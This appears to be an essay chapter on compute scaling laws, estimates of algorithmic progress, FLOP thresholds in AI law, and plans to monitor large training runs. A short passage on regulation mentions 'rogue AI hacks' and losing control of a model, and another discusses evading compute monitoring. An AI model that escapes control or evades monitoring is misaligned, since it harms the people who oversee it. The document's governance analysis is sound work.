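L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since no model can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs.

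Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford either a larger model or more data. If the developer strikes the best balance, the formula simplifies to

L = E + K / C^0.154,

where C is the training compute and K is another constant. The exponent is the one that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give for Hoffmann's experiments.

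Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4, of which 1.9 is irreducible. The remaining 0.5 is the part that training can reduce. Ten times as much compute multiplies it by 10^-0.154, or 0.70, so the developer can expect a loss of

1.9 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 2.25.

Another tenfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 2.15. Loss is a logarithm of probability, so at a loss of 2.4 the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 9%. After a hundredfold increase in compute, this probability rises to about 12%, and it can never exceed 15%. Halving the reducible part of the loss always takes about 90 times as much compute.

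These predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had a relationship between computing and performance that anyone could test in this way.

### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and McCandlish's group advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Given ten times the compute, the group recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's group later found that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

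DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on most tests and needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

The earlier advice from Kaplan's group was wrong partly because the group studied small models, left out some of the parameters, and used the same warm-up period, in which training starts gently, for runs of every length. Ho and colleagues calculated that following the corrected advice would by itself cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. Even a model's loss therefore depends on both the amount of training compute and how the developer used it.

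### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict loss, and nobody has a comparable formula for what a model can do. A small change in prediction can greatly change how often a model succeeds at a task with many steps. If a calculation takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole calculation right in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who saw only the final answers might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

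Loss, which some people have proposed as a yardstick for AI progress, also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so figures from different developers are often not comparable. Developers can also make a model much more useful without lowering its pretraining loss. Gundlach's group gives the example of training a model to follow instructions.

Compute relates to ability in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to ability. Scaling laws describe the first step well, but only for a particular method and kind of data.

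### How fast the required compute falls

Ho and colleagues measured in 2024 how quickly better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given loss. They gathered results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, 231 of which had enough detail to use. They assumed that newer methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it does, by a percentage that compounds every year. They added this assumption to Hoffmann's formula and fitted the formula to the results.

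The preferred version of the formula gave a halving time of about eight months, which contradicted Cotra's assumption. At that rate, the computing needed for a given ability falls almost threefold per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, and pooling the ten best versions of the formula widened it to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed for a given ability. Computing budgets grew about a million-fold in the same period, and Ho's group attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data. Nobody has observed the reduction directly, because nobody trained a 2014 model with anything like the compute of 2023.

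The calculation also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

A second estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive.

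They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

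e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year.

The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give yearly reductions by factors of 5 and 4, and the third gives a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 per year. Based on the same figures, better methods account for a little over half of that rise and more compute for the rest. With k taken from individual generations, the share due to methods ranges from about 47 to 73%. This share is much higher than in the 2024 study, but that study covered earlier years and considered only how well models predict text.

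### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates treat better methods as a fixed multiplier on compute. Gundlach's group tested this by training small models. They started with a modern transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the change from the previous design, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

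The previous design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as the researchers trained both designs with more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level they used for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the early transformer.

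The 2022 correction to the scaling laws added a factor of 3.7 at that level, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The total saving is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold per year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the new design and the correction, which both help large training runs more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

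Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. If developers keep using the transformer and increase their compute, its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline will record rapid progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that, like Kimi K2, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow, but it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

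This is a good reason to distrust a single multiplier, but the figure of 352 is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the curve by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the curve's slope would greatly change the result. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data.

Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select text carefully and generate some of it with other models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which is hard to explain by design alone.

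### Catching up with the leaders

An estimate from December 2025 put the yearly reduction in training compute much higher, at 16 to 60 times. For each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the analyst found the first model to reach it and later models that reached it with less training compute, then drew a line through them to measure how quickly the compute needed to match the first model fell. The median reduction across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

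Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how the compute needed for a given ability can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

One critic objected that the results varied too much between score levels to be trusted. The yearly reduction ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the score level and the choice of data. Removing two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the average only from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the critic was mostly wrong to suspect that they had produced the high average.

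Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Many of those models also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. When the two forecast one model's score over the following year, their figures were close, at 20-fold and about 13-fold.

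Even if a figure for the compute needed to catch up is right, it doesn't apply to the company in the lead. Followers can train their models on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation didn't reduce the compute that required.

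| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models | almost 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of 179 models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 | 2.1-fold | depends on scale |
| Catching up, December 2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
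| Epoch AI's best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The differences between these estimates compound quickly. If an ability took 10^25 FLOP of training two years ago, it would now take about 10^24 FLOP at a threefold reduction per year, or about 3 × 10^21 at a sixtyfold reduction. Epoch AI's figure includes the training that follows pretraining, which most of the others leave out. It is probably the most useful figure for current models, but it is a guess, and Epoch AI's range covers a factor of 25.

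### Compute spent on each answer

Reasoning models released since o1 in 2024 use much more inference compute for each answer. Gundlach's group cites an estimate that the gain is equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had also started to use much more reinforcement learning at the time, so the faster trend could come from longer reasoning, reinforcement learning, or both.

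The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of inference compute more directly by giving the same models different token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mainly uses a time horizon like METR's, but for cybersecurity tasks and with a success rate of 80%. The best models' time horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

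The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A tester who kept the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

More inference compute doesn't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

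AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, or somewhat more slowly. As a rule of thumb, it gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the relationship it found, since a working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour but is given about 1,000 times as many tokens.

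A budget of 50 million tokens is still small compared with training. If a model the size of Kimi K2 had to process every token afresh, it would need

2 × (32 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) = 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

about a millionth of the compute used to train it. But twenty times the budget costs twenty times as much for every task, whereas the developer pays for training only once. A model's training compute gives no indication of how much its users will spend on each task.

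### What drove the gains of 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

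Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is weaker. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace, but he thought the scores of unreleased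 models ruled that out.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a larger change in the research. Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. To double that pace, effective compute must grow 576-fold (24 × 24) a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency must grow 144-fold, which is almost 2.8 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

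Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra calculated that if labour and experiments matter equally, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by about four to nine to achieve this. She raised her guess to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

METR's conclusion about training compute leaves open how much Anthropic spent on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. The argument uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

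labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI quadruples the labour and the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. The labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast and the compute alone 1.9 times. With this correction, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

The size of the correction depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli inferred from the company's incentives. It also depends on what counts as due to AI. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the effect of that added compute too.

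Other accounts attribute more of the progress to compute. Alexander reported that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed about threefold, which leaves 3.6-fold for physical compute, slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. In November, however, one of the lab's leaders told an interviewer that its recent gains came in large part from AI helping to build its successors.

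These accounts can all be right because Alexander described average growth over several years, METR described a recent change at one company, and Google DeepMind described a single model at another. Compute could have driven most of the progress up to 2025, and AI-assisted research could have driven most of Anthropic's acceleration since. METR had by far the best access to evidence about Anthropic, so its finding that research there has sped up deserves more weight than outside guesses. I give less weight to its 80% figure, because METR itself called it substantially uncertain and Tadepalli's objection is reasonable.

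### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Compute has grown as methods have improved. In the data that Ho's group used in 2024, the newest models had both the best methods and the most compute, so their effects are hard to separate with a statistical fit. Some methods also help only in large training runs, and researchers may not recognize their value until someone has paid for such a run.

Each input also helps to increase the other. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Better models then bring in revenue that pays for more chips, a cycle Todd describes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Developers also use inference compute to generate training data, so one model's output can improve the next model without the compute that produced it being counted in the next model's training total.

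Companies also keep many of the relevant figures secret. One outside analyst guessed that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train, which would have made extra compute a natural explanation for its jump in ability. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the guess doubtful, though Mythos could be an exception.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much of it comes from more chips and how much from better methods. According to *METR Time Horizons*, some people inside AI companies thought progress came largely from buying more chips. Adding chips at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so they expected progress to slow if human-level AI hadn't arrived by then. If better methods matter more, progress could continue after spending levels off, unless finding those methods also depends on ever larger experiments.

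A direct test would be to train old designs with modern amounts of compute. At the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training an LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $130,000. The real cost would be higher, because LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips and researchers would need many runs to find good settings. A single run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $100 million at the same price and produce a model that nobody wants to use.

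## Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators who want to regulate powerful AI can't wait for such experiments, so they have written FLOP thresholds into law based on the evidence they had. Setting a threshold is a kind of forecast, because whoever sets it predicts that the dangerous models will be above it and that regulators can safely ignore most of those below. That forecast can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later if better methods produce dangerous models with less compute.

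### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations, which most American legislators have used since. A company that used more than that to train a model, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the drafters had future models in mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

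The order also set a threshold for speed. Companies had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 30% of its peak, would complete 10^26 operations in 39 days. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly gives the training thresholds in operations per second. A machine that ran at 10^26 operations per second would be 45 million times as fast as LineShine.

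The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches a year later.

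California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returns to the 10^26 threshold. The statutory definition quoted by the California Department of Technology counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that New York also uses 10^26.

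Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties but the same compute threshold. In the new law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may call for more legislation.

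### The case for a cheap first filter

The best-known defence of these thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter, rather than as a measure of risk, to decide which models warrant notification and closer testing. The test results would then determine what the developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because it rises with ability and developers can estimate it before training ends.

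A compute threshold also spares smaller developers the cost of complying. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak, 10^26 FLOP costs about $185 million. Universities and most startups can't spend that much on a model, so the rules don't apply to them. A company that can spend that much can also pay for safety tests.

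This defence works well against the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, since a closer look will show that they are. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because the filter excludes that model from closer examination. Heim and Koessler recommended updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures, so their case depends on regulators doing both.

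Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are an unreliable filter because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can make a small model more capable through better data, distillation or longer reasoning. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

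One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Training Falcon's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. A threshold between those two figures would have covered Falcon but not the more capable Llama model.

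Hooker and her opponents agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy but disagreed about whether it is good enough for deciding which models to examine first. Her example compares models from different years, but the comparison is fair because a statutory threshold usually has to last several years.

### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose that some dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed his order. If the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, the rate that Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses, then three years later it takes

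10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, it takes

10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Both results are below the European threshold as well as the American one. At the rental price above, the cost of training falls from $185 million to about $7 million in the first case and less than $1 million in the second.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | FLOP for the same ability after three years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
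|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |

These rates describe general ability, and the compute needed for a specific skill, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for an ability falls from the American threshold to about the European one in three years. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was trained with less than a third of the compute set by the European threshold.

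Developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

Raising the threshold would keep the list short but leave out models as capable as those that first worried legislators. If the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to attack a power grid, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If regulators mainly want early warning of abilities nobody has seen before, it should rise with the largest training runs. A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold of the second kind, which would cover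 every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. They expected it to cover only about 15 new models a year.

### Claude models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026) published the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and his colleague Sam McCandlish discussed what it meant for regulation. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the 2020 study of how predictably language models improve with compute, now warned against inferring too much from compute.

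According to backslashN's LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of these models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, since training one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more compute. But the duties tied to each frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run might miss them too, since it would be 10^26 FLOP if another company has used 10^27.

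The total also depends on what counts as training. Under the AI Act, developers include the compute they use to generate synthetic training data. California's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate the training text with an older model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the AI Act and 8 × 10^25 under a literal reading of California's definition. Anthropic hasn't said whether its figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data.

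McCandlish argued that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, because much recent improvement came from better algorithms. He expected progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. IT之家 reported that he therefore wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

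McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has recommended a lower threshold, covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It also suggests reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps adding a threshold based on capabilities, since the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

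McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although claiming superior efficiency also promotes Anthropic. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold lower threshold would offset only about two years of better methods. If it falls sixfold, the threshold would offset about 15 months. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a small company with an efficient method could train a dangerous model with revenue far below $500 million.

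McCandlish also said that relying on the old compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that SB 53 didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. Lowering the FLOP threshold might not be enough to cover such cases, because SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and Anthropic's proposal keeps that condition.

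### Tests of ability

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The law directs it to prefer criteria that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute over capabilities, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until somebody has trained and tested it. The department could recommend lowering the compute threshold, but these instructions make it hard to recommend replacing it.

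In November 2026, an expert group convened by Newsom helped prepare recommendations for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for a state power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented them as required standards for all AI companies. By early December, Congress had three serious bills that would set up a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Regulators would still need a rule for choosing which models to evaluate, so a compute threshold could keep the role that Heim and Koessler gave it.

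### Outside estimates of training compute

Outsiders who estimate a model's training compute guess how many chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently, or work backwards from the model's price to its size. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the work of some 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips and lowered his guess for the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also cut his forecast for the largest models of 2027 from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

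To fit the new figure, Nesov changed his assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, how fully the chips were used and how much training text there was per parameter. Any of these could be wrong, and one upper limit from Anthropic isn't enough to tell which. An outside estimate like this may easily be off by a factor of three, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Regulators therefore need the developer's own records to enforce a threshold.

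The disclosure also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. If a model took a third of the compute that outsiders had assumed, its methods were three times as efficient as they had thought. That equals about seven months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The estimated yearly rate changes only if the error has grown or shrunk over time. If outsiders had overestimated the compute for every generation of models by the same factor, the methods would have been more efficient from the start but improved just as fast.

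### Plans to monitor large training runs

Several proposals for international agreements rely on finding and monitoring the computers that could train dangerous AI. backslashN described one of them, Plan A, under which governments could let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. But if frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another participant in the discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners expected, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

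A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about five months on 25,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed. Inspectors have a good chance of noticing a site of that size. In the same time, 1,000 chips can complete a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and 125 chips can complete one of 5 × 10^23. The 125 chips would fit in an ordinary office building if it had enough power and cooling. Even the largest of these clusters, with a peak of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, would have been below the executive order's reporting threshold for clusters.

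Nesov was less worried, because the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable's first version took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods found since are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That reply is fair for now, but by the same reasoning another threefold improvement would cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 8,000 chips running for five months.

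Governments could try to slow improvements in AI methods by limiting the compute available for research. To test this idea, Barnett used the original publications to estimate the compute behind 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap set at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a day and a half.

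Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures exclude failed attempts and much of the testing needed to check that a method still helps in large models. This matters for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The compute used for innovations was also rising 2.5-fold a year, so caps could have more effect in future. Still, limiting only large training runs would leave researchers free to make many of the discoveries that let later models be trained within the limit.

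Some recent proposals target research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and research on more capable models, and to cap the share used for that research. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent disaster unless stronger measures follow.

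A cap of this kind covers small experiments as well as large training runs, so it holds up better when methods improve. But it still depends on knowing where the chips are. Lifland (2026) warned in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

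## Chip totals, gigawatts and training loss in forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on the computing speed of one affordable machine. In 2025 and 2026, people who forecast AI progress from hardware mostly measured whole data centres and national stocks of chips. Some researchers built forecasting models in which compute is one of several inputs. Others wanted to judge progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

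### From gigawatts to intelligence

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In *Abundant Intelligence*, published that September, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth.

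Altman's logarithm resembles Ho and colleagues' formula for benchmark scores, but theirs also has a term for methods and data, which accounted for a little over half of the rise in leading models' scores. Altman's rule has no such term, although he wrote in the same post that the price of using a given level of AI was falling quickly. He also didn't define a unit of intelligence, so although every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount under his rule, readers can't work out how large that amount is or which tasks it is enough for.

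The claim about gigawatts needs more steps. Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips that draw about 120 kilowatts, and each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If all ten gigawatts went to such racks, they would power six million chips, with a combined peak speed of

6,000,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

At 30% of that speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP every six hours. The argument is reasonable for tutoring, because existing models can already explain school subjects and the number of students they can help at once depends on the number of chips. For cancer, Altman left out the most important step, which is getting data and methods from which a model could learn to find a cure. Doctors would still have to test the cure on patients, which takes years however fast the computers are.

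According to interview excerpts in *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's staff said the company had treated each major GPT number as a hundredfold step in scale, so the half step to GPT-4.5 stood for a tenfold increase. This convention ranked the models by how much had gone into them, although customers naturally read the numbers as a ranking of ability.

### What national totals count

In August 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 2,185 EFLOPS* put the national total at about 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second (one EFLOPS is 10^18). By Carlsmith's estimate, that is enough for 2.2 million human brains, a thousand times as many as LineShine, but as with LineShine, it doesn't mean that China had that many artificial minds.

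The headline does not specify a number format, and chips do less precise arithmetic faster. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. China's total is therefore equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.1 million if it refers to 8-bit.

An estimate for a single site is more informative. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how two Epoch AI writers used satellite images to measure the rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. A building can't run more chips than it can cool, so they used the measurements to estimate that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. One had not yet opened, and they inferred from Huawei's sales figures that the other three held about 105,000 of its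 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in electricity is smaller. If Horinger's buildings are equally powerful, the three in use get about 380 H100s' worth of computing from each megawatt, while Nvidia's racks would get about 1,500. Comparing gigawatts would therefore overstate China's computing capacity about fourfold.

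But a comparison in chips makes its models look much weaker than they are. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a site that is 14 times smaller is

log(14) / log(3.3) ≈ 2.2 years

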